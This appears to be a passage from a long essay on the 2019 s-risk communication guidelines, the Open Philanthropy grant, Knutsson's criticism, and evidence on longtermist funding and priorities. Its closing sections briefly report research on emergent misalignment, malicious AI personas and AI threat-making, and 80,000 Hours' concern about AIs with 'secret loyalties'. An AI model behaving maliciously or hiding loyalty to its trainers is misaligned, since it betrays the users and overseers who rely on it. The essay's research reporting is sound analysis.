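| Extremism | Promote cooperation and compromise | Mention moral uncertainty, moral trade and the dangers of acting alone |
| Conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

Beckstead bolded the request to mention ways of reducing astronomical harms because it was especially important to the foundation. But he attached the most conditions to it. He asked writers to mention such ways only if they were comfortable doing so, thought it might help, had an audience receptive to unusual ideas, and followed the foundation's guidelines.

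### The fear of violence

Vollmer and colleagues considered three beliefs dangerous in combination: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value even against nearly everyone else's wishes, and that one should act on one's ideas literally and creatively. Someone who held all three might try to cause extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. Vollmer and colleagues already discouraged acting alone, and they regarded taking ideas seriously as central to effective altruism, so they proposed to do less to promote pessimism about the future.

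To test this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that of 10,000 readers, 20% are pessimists, 2% would act alone and half take their ideas literally. If these traits are independent, 20 people have all three. Halving the number of pessimists would cut this to 10. Halving the number of people willing to act alone would do the same, and nobody would have to keep quiet about a belief that may be true. The answer in the 2019 guidelines was that some people will come to favour acting alone despite everyone's best efforts. This is plausible, since the most dangerous readers are probably also the hardest to dissuade.

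The authors also thought that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire, and so increase suffering. They also expected the guidelines to bring joint retreats with leading AI safety researchers, access to large donors and advice from senior colleagues. They believed that many of the recommendations would be worth following even if nobody reciprocated, because doing so would protect their reputation. The fear of violence may have been entirely sincere, but the foundation also had a lot to gain from the guidelines.

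Both documents firmly opposed violence. Anyone who committed or advocated severe violence for the greater good, such as robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a charity, would be unwelcome in effective altruism.

Vollmer and colleagues wrote that they did not ask anyone to "lie or distort your views", and that honesty should take priority over cooperation if the two conflicted irresolvably. Beckstead was more specific, writing that he would consider it counterproductive if writers treated ideas as more plausible than they believed them to be, cited work that did not deserve it, or supported proposals they found unpromising. These clauses clearly rule out false statements, but they are less useful on silence, because someone who thinks the future will be bad can avoid the subject without saying anything false.

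### What the foundation conceded

In their advice on balanced writing, Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, "on empirical grounds", that the long-term future will be very positive. They inferred that the best case for focusing on s-risks comes from "fairly strong normative assumptions" or from neglectedness.

They cited no survey, and their document's purpose gave them a reason to emphasise optimism. But they knew the field well, and the remark weakened their own side's case, which makes it more credible.

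Someone with a symmetric view might prioritise s-risks because they expect the future to be bad. The remark largely undermines this argument, since most of the people who had thought hardest about s-risks apparently did not expect this. For an optimist with a symmetric view, the main remaining reason is neglectedness, so the priority claim depends on there being good projects that nobody has funded.

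The concession is consistent with the more modest conclusions that s-risks can be bad on nearly every moral view and deserve a share of resources. It also doesn't restore the link with negative utilitarianism, because the strong moral assumptions might be the procreation asymmetry or a steep form of prioritarianism. But it means the broad case was not the main reason most s-risk researchers chose their work, unless neglectedness alone persuaded them.

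The word "positive" can also mislead. Suppose a researcher and an optimist both expect a future with 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The optimist weighs the two equally and values this future at +98. If the researcher thinks suffering matters 100 times as much, its value is 99 − 100 = −1, so the researcher considers it bad overall despite making the same prediction. A reader who learned only that s-risk researchers were optimistic "on empirical grounds" could easily miss this.

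The foundation's public appeal to donors that December was broader. It recommended the foundation to longtermists who trusted its strategy and met at least one of three conditions: they gave significant credence to suffering-focused ethics, thought s-risks were "not unlikely" compared with very positive futures, or considered the work particularly neglected and reasonably tractable. A donor could qualify by being worried about the probability of s-risks, although most suffering-focused researchers seem to have been more optimistic. The appeal did at least list suffering-focused ethics first, so donors could see that it was relevant.

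### The Open Philanthropy grant

In July 2019 the foundation received a two-year grant of $1,000,000 from Open Philanthropy. The grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, lists Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel as the investigators. Spread evenly, the money would cover about half of the foundation's planned 2020 budget of $994,000.

Open Philanthropy said that it also valued preventing suffering, but that such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about the foundation's work so far. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and other grantees in the field to emphasize objectives that different value systems share more than they had. The page does not mention the guidelines.

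In December the foundation wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. The funder wanted more careful communication and gave money to an organisation that had just promised it, and the same person worked on both the guidelines and the grant. This does not prove that the guidelines were a condition of the grant, but a formal condition might have made little difference, because the foundation already had a strong incentive to communicate in ways the funder liked.

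### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson had argued in a paper that the world-destruction objection also applies to traditional utilitarianism. He had been a researcher at the foundation's research institute, and by 2019 he was a doctoral student at Stockholm University. Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, sent him both sets of guidelines on 18 July. Knutsson objected, and on 29 July he proposed that the institute remove him from its website.

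In an essay that October, Knutsson (2019) accused people in effective altruism of using money and connections behind the scenes to influence which moral ideas others discussed. He quoted a message in which Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and accepted that they meant promoting "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". Torges thought this was worthwhile because more widely read authors would take suffering-focused views into account. The foundation had already commented on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book.

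Knutsson also described pressure on particular pieces of writing. On 26 July, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his world-destruction paper, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. In September, a forum user quoted the paper in a post about replacing humanity with happier beings. According to Knutsson, Jonas Vollmer said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a professor who was giving a seminar on whether extinction would be good overall, but Knutsson did not know what Torges said.

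Some of the criticism rests on the organisations' own documents, and some on Knutsson's word or guesses.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Beckstead worked with the foundation on the guidelines and investigated its grant | The foundation's post and Open Philanthropy's page |
| The foundation advised writers, including scholars, not to discuss how the future could be bad overall | The guidelines |
| Torges asked about changing the title or abstract of Knutsson's paper | Knutsson's account of a message |
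| The guidelines were binding on people whom the foundation employed or funded | Knutsson's understanding of a conversation |
| Knutsson could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines | Knutsson's account |
| Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines | Knutsson's inference from a conversation with a manager at the foundation |
| Beckstead may have used the grant to suppress rival moral views | Knutsson's speculation |

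Knutsson tried to settle some of these matters by writing to both organisations. He asked Open Philanthropy's representatives whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, explicitly or implicitly, and whether anyone there had said that guidelines would make it larger or more likely. According to his paraphrase, they twice replied that they had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson (2019) separately recorded his exchange with Torges, in which he put similar questions to the foundation and also asked whether Beckstead had edited its guidelines or wanted them to recommend his own dissertation. Torges replied that he could not share further information, and later said that the foundation was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue.

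Knutsson thought the version he first saw in July might have had stronger wording, but he no longer had access to it, and the foundation would not give him a copy. It is therefore unclear whether the authors softened the guidelines after he complained.

Organisations have many reasons not to answer a hostile critic, so their refusal is not evidence of a secret condition. The refusal is still awkward for organisations that had publicly praised openness, and it leaves the most serious accusation neither confirmed nor refuted.

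Knutsson doubted that fear of violence fully explained the guidelines. He pointed out that Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had promoted views close to traditional utilitarianism, which can also imply that killing everyone is right. He asked, in effect, why they worried only about pessimists if they were so worried about ethics leading to murder.

A good answer is that traditional utilitarianism recommends killing everyone only if something better will replace them, which nobody can arrange today, whereas for a pessimist the destruction alone is enough. In his guidelines, Beckstead also warned that discussing cosmic stakes alongside consequentialism could lead to extremism, and he asked ordinary longtermists to counter it. So he was worried about more than pessimists, but he did not ask longtermists to stop saying that the future could be wonderful.

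Knutsson wrote that he did not mean to accuse anyone at the foundation of malicious intentions. He also admitted that he had not asked many of the people he criticised to comment before he published, partly because he lacked the time. In a forum discussion of the essay, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one reader asked whether it was acceptable to attack people's reputations without having time to do it properly. This is a fair objection to his speculation about Beckstead's motives, but it does not affect the text of the guidelines or the grant page, which anyone can check.

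### Publication and the argument about fairness

The foundation published both sets of guidelines in December 2019, after some community members suggested making them public. It listed its handling of them among the year's mistakes, saying it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner. It did not withdraw the advice. It said it wanted people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writing to share its cooperative approach and its commitment against violence.

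In the comments, a reader welcomed Beckstead's half of the arrangement but questioned whether the trade was fair. People with symmetric views already regard astronomical suffering as terrible, so they give up little by mentioning it, whereas suffering-focused writers had to cite arguments against their own moral views and tone down their arguments against others. The reader asked whether Beckstead had mentioned negative utilitarianism, prioritarianism or tranquilism, and suggested separate organisations for working on s-risks and for promoting suffering-focused ethics.

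Vollmer replied that both documents recommended mentioning moral uncertainty and arguments important to the other side, while representing one's own views honestly. He thought that balanced arguments would also persuade more people in effective altruism. Workshops and early drafts had already attracted much more engagement than the foundation's previous writing on suffering-focused ethics. He added that most feedback on the guidelines had been positive, and that the foundation could change or drop them after a review.

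The reader accepted that the trade might be fair after all, but still saw a difference between what each side had to do.

Beckstead named none of the moral views on the reader's list, but he asked longtermists to point out when they were assuming that many flourishing future generations would be valuable. This request covered the most important disagreement, though pointing out an assumption is easier than presenting the best arguments against it. Only the suffering-focused side had to leave out a conclusion. The foundation also suggested that its writers cite opposing works in what they published, whereas Beckstead listed works by s-risk researchers as background reading for authors.

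A trade can be worthwhile even if one side gives up very little. Victoria gave up only 1% of her income, and this persuaded Paul to stop eating meat. If the foundation mainly wanted other longtermists to take s-risks seriously, it may have gained a lot for what it gave up. Someone who mainly wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics got much less, and the foundation did not claim to speak for everyone with those views.

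The reader also asked whether the guidelines discouraged people from arguing against work on extinction risks, or from advocating voluntary human extinction. Vollmer replied briefly that arguing against extinction-risk work seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context. He said he could not give a detailed public reply. The difference matters because a donor can reasonably prefer reducing s-risks to reducing extinction risks without wanting anyone to die, and an advocate must be able to say so.

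The foundation planned to reassess its costs and benefits at the end of 2020. Renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, it again described what both sets of guidelines recommend in *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, two and a half years after working on them with Beckstead. This suggests the guidelines had not been forgotten, but it is not evidence of how many people followed them. Debate about the subject also continued. In 2025 a forum user shared Knutsson's journal article *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, which discusses trade-offs between reducing extinction risks and reducing s-risks, and called it a perfect fit for a debate week on the forum.

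### When borrowed premises mislead

Advocates who rely chiefly on suffering-focused ethics often make the broad case for reducing s-risks, arguing from premises that their audience already accepts. The dispute raises the more general question of whether this is honest.

It is usually honest to offer someone a reason that isn't your own main reason. A vegetarian who objects to killing animals may tell her neighbour that eating less meat would lower his cholesterol. If she believes this and has good evidence, she has given him a real reason, and he can judge it without knowing why she stopped eating meat. Similarly, someone who gives suffering enormous weight can tell a classical utilitarian that s-risk work is neglected. The foundation's suggestion that writers sometimes appeal to the fact that "everyone agrees suffering is bad" is honest in the same way, because those writers also believe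 that suffering is bad.

The vegetarian's own reasons matter if her neighbour asks her to plan his meals. She might leave out fish even if fish would be good for his heart. He is now relying on her judgement as well as her argument, so he needs to know that her aims differ from his.

Donors often rely on charities in this way. Suppose a charity persuades a donor with a symmetric view that s-risk work is neglected. It then finds a project that would move one percentage point of probability from the worst future to the middling one but raise extinction risk by two points. With the values in the earlier example, the donor gains 1.05 from the first effect and loses 1.135 from the second, so for the donor the project does slightly more harm than good. If the charity's staff count only suffering, the project is clearly good for them, because they gain 1 from the first effect and 0.1 from the second,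 since extinction prevents suffering. They could sincerely recommend a project that the donor would reject. They might also keep asking for money after the field had grown and the neglectedness argument no longer applied to the donor.

Advocates therefore have to disclose more to an audience that will leave later decisions to them. It helped that the foundation mentioned suffering-focused ethics in its appeal to donors and that the written version of Daniel's 2017 talk stated the institute's values.

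Leaving out a belief can mislead as well. An article on preventing conflict between AI systems does not need a paragraph on whether its author thinks human survival is good. But if an author argues that money should move from preventing extinction to reducing s-risks, and privately thinks that human survival is bad, most readers would want to know. The argument might still be sound, but readers would check more carefully whether the author had underestimated the value of preventing extinction.

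An author's silence about pessimism is more misleading when authors coordinate on it. Suppose a reader thinks that either 10% or 60% of s-risk researchers believe the future will be bad overall, and reads articles by five of them, none of whom mentions such a belief. If pessimists always say so, the chance that none of the five mentions it is about 59% if 10% of researchers are pessimists and only 1% if 60% are, so the reader should strongly favour the lower figure. But if all five authors are following guidelines that discourage them from mentioning pessimism, their silence is no evidence for either figure. A reader who doesn't know about the guidelines will wrongly treat their silence as evidence, even if every sentence in the articles is true.

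This is the strongest objection to keeping the guidelines private, and it applies even if the grant had no conditions attached and everyone involved feared violence. Newspapers also limit what they print about suicide methods, because some readers might imitate them, but they can do so under published codes. A defender might reply that publicly warning about people who want to cause extinction could give someone the idea. That risk is real, but the foundation eventually decided it could publish the guidelines, and readers could then allow for what its writers might be leaving out.

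The case for restraint is weakest in academic work. Readers accept that advocates choose which arguments to emphasise, but philosophers reading a paper on the value of the future expect the author to follow the argument even to an ugly conclusion. Asking the author to discuss more objections can improve the paper, but asking them to avoid the conclusion defeats its purpose. Knutsson told Torges that his academic position was one of his reasons for not endorsing the guidelines. In the message Knutsson quoted, Torges mentioned that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had similar reservations.

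As a remedy, Beckstead suggested in a footnote that writers who go out of their way to discuss something can explain why. A longtermist who expects a wonderful future could say that she is discussing s-risks because other people weigh suffering differently. An s-risk advocate could likewise write, "I give suffering much more weight than happiness, but here is why you might support this work even if you don't." Some readers would stop reading there, because many people dismiss suffering-focused views. Those readers are also the most likely to feel deceived if they discovered the author's real reason later.

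## Whether longtermists changed their priorities

An author can follow the 2019 guidelines by adding a paragraph about s-risks without changing any decisions. There would be better evidence of changed priorities if an organisation ranked s-risks higher, a general longtermist funder gave s-risk groups a larger share of its money, or people with symmetric views joined those groups and stayed. Another sign would be if AI researchers without suffering-focused views began a project because an argument about s-risks convinced them.

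After 2019, a mention of s-risks became weaker evidence that the author took them seriously. If, before the guidelines, 80% of authors who took s-risks seriously mentioned them and only 10% of other authors did, a mention should have multiplied a reader's odds that the author took them seriously by eight. If the guidelines raised the share among other authors to 50%, a mention should multiply those odds by only 1.6. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), for example, has a chapter on whether the future will be good or bad, but it is weaker evidence of concern about s-risks because MacAskill had endorsed the guidelines.

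### How 80,000 Hours ranks s-risks

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also endorsed the guidelines. Its ranking of world problems is still better evidence of its priorities than a mention of s-risks, because it uses the ranking to advise people on their careers. In its profile *'S-risks'*, published in September 2022, it rates the problem "sometimes recommended". It accepts that s-risk work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on s-risks than on its top problems.

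80,000 Hours also notes that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than extinction. It guesses that these are much less likely than extinction itself, which is part of why it focuses more on extinction. It still thinks the future will very probably contain at least some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has ever seen. Many mixed futures are s-risks only in the broader sense of containing suffering on that scale.

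80,000 Hours accepted that s-risks deserve some attention but rejected the priority claim, at least for most of its readers. Its reasons were the probability and tractability of s-risks. Daniel had said that agreement about suffering could not settle these empirical questions. 80,000 Hours also said that the likelihood of s-risks was hard to know because so few people had studied them, and estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on reducing them. In 2026, it wrote that fewer than 10,000 people were working to reduce the risks of AI. Both figures are upper limits and come from different years, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but clearly far fewer people work on s-risks than on AI safety.

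The ranking changed in June 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) lists s-risks among the "emerging priorities", problems that are more speculative now but could become critical as AI develops. The same list includes the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment, the danger that humanity hands control to AI step by step. In 2026 the 80,000 Hours website still had s-risks on this secondary list. The core problems were loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change.

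This gives s-risks a visible place, but it is weak evidence that anyone at 80,000 Hours had become more worried about them. The organisation said it made the new list because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, might arrive by 2030. Its only profile of s-risks was still the one from 2022. The site's archive had eleven items tagged with the topic, nine of them podcast episodes. One item was about feeding the world through a nuclear winter, so counting tags would exaggerate how much the organisation had said about astronomical suffering.

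### Surveys and the 2025 debate

No survey of effective altruists or their leaders seems to report how many prioritize s-risks over extinction risks. Without one figure from before 2016 and another from recent years, nobody can tell whether that share rose or fell. Surveys of the general public cannot replace these figures, because most respondents have never had to allocate a longtermist budget.

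A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum came closer. It ran from 17 to 23 March 2025 and concerned the claim that extra work does more good by lowering the chance of "our extinction" than by improving the futures in which we survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). Users voted by placing their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" (*Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*) and could attach a comment.

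The vote does not show how much support there was for reducing s-risks, because people could disagree with the statement for two different reasons. Someone who wanted to prevent astronomical suffering would have placed their avatar near "strong disagree", and so would someone who expected a pleasant future and wanted to make it magnificent. People also chose whether to take part and voted in public, so the result cannot be taken to represent all longtermists.

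The definition of extinction also made the vote harder to interpret, because a researcher could vote against the statement without having changed her mind about anything. "Our" referred to intelligent life originating on Earth, so if an AI killed everyone and settled the galaxy, this would not count as extinction. Most work on AI safety therefore counted as increasing the value of survival, although many of the people doing it would have said they were trying to prevent human extinction.

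The debate shows that a prominent longtermist forum had come to treat the quality of the future as a serious alternative priority to survival. The title of one post that week was a question about whether increasing the value of futures was tractable, and doubt about tractability is also the main practical objection to s-risk work.

### Money

The clearest figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors, chiefly the programmer Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. It supports work on AI, biosecurity and other threats to humanity's future, and has no special commitment to suffering-focused ethics.

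| Round | Recommended for the Center on Long-Term Risk |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $1,327,000 |
| 2025 | $200,000 |
| 2026 | $362,000 |

The first figure is from *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $207,000 and $155,000, with Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as the donors. These grants do not suggest steadily growing support, but they are poor evidence of a decline. In 2023, a funding shortfall forced the Center on Long-Term Risk to budget for much less than the year before, according to its *Transparency* page. Its fundraising appeal at the time sought $2,170,000 to build up a year's reserves and reverse some of the cuts. A large grant to a charity in that position need not mean that the donors had given s-risks a higher priority.

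The 2025 round is the most informative because the whole budget is public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, including $200,000 for the center, or about 0.6%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, was due to receive $1,607,000, though most of that depended on other donors matching it. Evaluators on the fund's main panel assigned the center nothing. Its funding came from a panel on freedom ($83,000) and a calculation that averaged all the evaluators' judgements ($117,000).

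A small share of funding is compatible with the modest version of the broad case, which holds that s-risks deserve some funding. It is hard to reconcile with the view that general longtermist funders now regard s-risks as a top priority. They might still value additional spending on s-risks highly but see few places to spend it. In that case, one would expect them to fill the Center on Long-Term Risk's budget, but the center was still seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep a year's reserves, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

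The 2025 and 2026 amounts were small compared with the center's income. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry records income of £2,310,362 for 2024, a little under $3 million, and spending of £2,355,759. The center names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Macroscopic Ventures and Community Foundation Ireland as institutional donors, and it also receives money from individuals. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant in 2019, with the stated aim of encouraging a different style of communication. There seems to be no public figure for the share of longtermist money that reaches s-risk groups, or for how that share has changed since 2016.

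### A research director who was not suffering-focused

For six months in 2025, Mia Taylor was interim research director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, although she did not hold suffering-focused views. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she would leave for Forethought in August because she thought she could do more good working on other longtermist priorities. In a footnote, she attributed this judgement largely to her ethical differences with the center.

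Taylor's appointment supports the claim that people can find s-risk research worth doing without giving suffering special weight, but her departure counts against the priority claim for people like her. She had worked in the field and knew its best projects, so ignorance of them is unlikely to explain why she preferred something else. This is only one case, and people change jobs for many reasons, but few others have tested the broad case so directly. She still intended to stay in touch with s-risk researchers and look for ways to help in her new work, roughly as one would expect from someone who thinks s-risks deserve a share of effort.

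### Yudkowsky and fates worse than extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless its makers solve very hard technical problems. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, written for the website Arbital, he considered outcomes worse than human extinction and proposed that engineers choose AI designs far from any that would produce one.

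Suppose engineers give an AI a complete formula for everything humans value, and an error flips its sign. The AI would then pursue whatever humans would most hate. An AI designed only to carry out a limited task would contain no such formula. If it failed, it might still kill everyone, but it would be much less likely to fill the universe with suffering. Yudkowsky thought designers could stay further from these worst cases than from ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to be useful is already close to one that could destroy the world.

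This argument doesn't depend on how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, or who mainly values art and friendship, can agree that torment is worse than extinction and that a precaution against it is sensible if it takes few resources. The argument resembles Daniel's suggestion that an AI that escaped human control should at least not create sentient programs.

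The s-risk advocates' moral case was therefore unnecessary, even if their writing helped draw attention to the problem. Yudkowsky accepted s-risks as a constraint on how to design AI, but his main public warning was still that AI would kill everyone. His example is good evidence that people can worry about s-risks without accepting negative utilitarianism, but it provides no evidence that this concern changed what he thought most urgent.

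### Malevolent leaders

In April 2020, Althaus and Baumann published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They pointed out that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had contributed to some of history's worst catastrophes. Such people could make war more likely, and with advanced technology they might cause human extinction or astronomical suffering. Althaus and Baumann suggested developing tests for these traits that are hard to cheat, strengthening political institutions, and guarding against similar traits in AI.

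Both men had spent years working on s-risks, and this concern clearly helped to produce the work. Sadism is connected with s-risks because a sadistic dictator, unlike a merely selfish one, may want suffering that brings no advantage. But a reader who cared only about extinction could accept the same proposals, because the two men argued that they would reduce both kinds of risk.

The Center on Long-Term Risk quickly took up the subject. Its plans for 2021 made malevolence its second focus area and proposed studying how an AI could come to want to create suffering. But the Center is an s-risk group and was adopting a proposal by two s-risk researchers, so its decision is weak evidence about other longtermists' priorities.

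The wider attention to people who might use AI to seize power would be better evidence. 80,000 Hours had listed "risks of stable totalitarianism" among its emerging challenges, and in June 2025 it put AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking. Its explanation covers small groups gaining and perhaps keeping extraordinary power, and "secret loyalties", where an AI appears to serve the public but works for whoever trained it. The explanation does not mention malevolence or astronomical suffering.

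The reason for worrying about power grabs affects what people do about them. If the danger is illegitimate power, the remedy is to stop anyone from seizing it, and it matters little whether that person is kind. Screening candidates for office or for senior jobs at AI companies could help if the danger is a sadist in power, even if power grabs remained just as likely. 80,000 Hours prioritized the problem because of the danger of illegitimate power. Preventing power grabs also keeps sadists from seizing control, so s-risk reducers benefit without having had to convince 80,000 Hours that suffering deserved more weight.

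### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Cooperative AI is a research field that studies how AI systems can reach arrangements with one another and with people that benefit everyone. An AI that is safe on its own may still do harm in a conflict. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out an agenda for the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), covering skills such as understanding others' intentions, communicating with them and making credible commitments. They gave broad reasons for the research, from self-driving cars sharing a road to nations avoiding war.

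The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss grantmaker with a strong interest in preventing s-risks. Concern about s-risks mattered much more here than in Yudkowsky's case, because it helped motivate the funding. Conflict between powerful AI systems had been a leading worry of s-risk researchers, who feared that one system might threaten to create suffering and then carry out the threat.

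The researchers the foundation attracted did not need to share that worry. A computer scientist can study how machines negotiate because she wants safer markets, and take a grant without ever having heard of s-risks. People concerned about s-risks funded work that others already found interesting, which makes the foundation a good example of what moral cooperation can achieve but a doubtful example of persuasion.

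Some support for s-risk research is also less independent than it looks. The original grantmaker, now called Macroscopic Ventures, is one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's donors. The Cooperative AI Foundation has in turn helped pay for the center's research on spite in AI. Counting each grant as a separate sign that longtermists had taken up s-risks would partly count the same original donors twice.

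### Better Futures

Forethought's 2025 *Better Futures* essays come from the centre of the longtermist movement but challenge its traditional emphasis on survival. They argue that humanity may well survive yet achieve only a small part of what it could. This seems helpful to s-risk advocates, who have always said that survival is not enough.

How much it helps depends on why the expected future falls short of the best possible one. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Futures in which humanity survives are worth 10 on average, with good outcomes contributing 15 and bad ones −5. The expected value of the future is then 8, and possible improvements compare as follows.

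| Improvement | New expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee survival | 10 | 2 |
| Turn every future worse than extinction into one worth 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Turn every surviving future into the best possible one | 80 | 72 |

Avoiding terrible futures would gain twice as much as guaranteeing survival, so a longtermist who accepts these figures should give s-risks more attention relative to extinction. But most of the possible gain would come from turning mediocre futures into excellent ones. The same average of 10 could also come from good outcomes that contribute 60 and bad ones that contribute −50, in which case removing the bad ones would gain 40, more than half of the 72.

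The essays mostly describe the first kind of world, where the likely failure is a pleasant but disappointing future. *Convergence and Compromise* does discuss threats as an obstacle to good outcomes, since groups that could bargain for a better world might also extort one another by threatening to create things the other side hates. A similar worry led s-risk researchers to study conflict. But the series as a whole raises the priority of securing excellent futures more than that of avoiding terrible ones.

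Some work would both protect the chance of an excellent future and remove a path to a terrible one, such as stopping a dictator who could make one set of values permanent. In other cases, longtermists would have to choose between the two aims. They might spend a million dollars on research into what would make a digital civilisation flourish, or on making AI systems less likely to carry out threats. *Better Futures* gives reasons to move money from preventing extinction to either project. Someone with a symmetric view who accepts its picture of the future has no general reason to choose the work on threats, unless that work is more neglected or easier to achieve.

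Taylor's move fits this pattern. She left a group that tries to prevent the worst futures to join the one that published these essays, because her values differed from her employer's.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk has also changed how it describes itself publicly. For 2020, its parent organisation described its mission as building a community to reduce s-risks. In 2026, the center describes its goal on its *About us* page as addressing "worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI". It lists two current concerns, harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. The center does not use the term "s-risk" in this mission statement, although it still does in other updates.

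On the same page, the center states that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and possible artificial minds. It holds that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", and it commits to value pluralism and cooperation. A donor with a symmetric view can therefore see where the center's judgements may differ from their own.

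The Center on Long-Term Risk's projects have become more like ordinary AI safety research. In one stream of work, it studies the "personas" of language models, which are stable patterns of behaviour that resemble a character. Its researchers helped discover "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. The center considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks because a powerful AI with such a character might cause harm on purpose. It also tested whether an AI trained on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss becomes spiteful elsewhere. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the center announced that it would narrow this work to malevolent personas.

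The other stream concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AI systems might agree in advance to aim any threats against each other at a harmless substitute. If a threat is then carried out, nobody suffers, and neither side has given up its bargaining position. In February 2026 the center held a workshop on how AI companies could make such arrangements more likely, and in April it published a research agenda. It had too few people for this work, so it ran an online course in August to find more.

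OpenAI and Anthropic have both published follow-up research on emergent misalignment. This may be the most valuable uptake for an s-risk group, since those companies build the AI systems. But it does not show that they accepted the group's moral arguments, because a company has ample commercial reason to stop its chatbot from becoming malicious, and its engineers can use a method without knowing why others developed it.

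In its plans for 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. It wanted a reputation for research whose value outsiders could recognise. So the center moved towards AI safety priorities at least as much as people in AI safety moved towards s-risks.

### Explaining the shift

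Since 2016, longtermists have come to list s-risks regularly, some general funders have supported s-risk groups, and related research has spread. The broad case may have caused some of this, but the growth of AI safety explains most of it more simply. 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to AGI, and placed s-risks on its list of emerging problems alongside others that AI might create. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, about $29 million of the $34.33 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). A small group that studies dangerous AI can attract attention and applicants as interest in AI grows, even if nobody's view of suffering has changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship, but by then it was offering research on language models.

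If the broad case had been the main cause, concern should also have grown about s-risks that have little to do with AI, such as spreading wild animals to other planets, but there is little sign that it did.

Growing concern for digital minds is another explanation, and a harder one to separate from the broad case. S-risk advocates may have helped make the subject respectable, since Daniel's "voiceless" minds were among their first examples. But people can also become concerned for other reasons. Language models that talk fluently about themselves make users wonder whether they feel anything, and philosophers debated machine consciousness long before anyone spoke of s-risks. Judging by their titles, three of the nine podcast episodes that 80,000 Hours tagged with s-risks are about digital minds or whether AI is conscious.

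Concern for digital minds also leads to different priorities. Someone who expects machines to be conscious may want to give them legal rights, or to create vast numbers of happy ones. 80,000 Hours is right to list the moral status of digital minds separately from s-risks, because a society could treat such minds well on average and still leave a few in torment.

Reciprocity may account for some mentions and perhaps some of the funding, since the 2019 grant was openly meant to encourage cooperative communication. It is a weaker explanation for 80,000 Hours' ranking. An organisation that only wanted to reciprocate could have acknowledged astronomical suffering without publishing a separate profile, and would have had little reason to recommend s-risk work to any of its readers. That profile is probably the best evidence that the broad case persuaded anyone outside the suffering-focused groups.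 In it, 80,000 Hours cites DiGiovanni on the idea that value is more complex than disvalue and gives weight to neglectedness, but still concludes that most people should work on something else.
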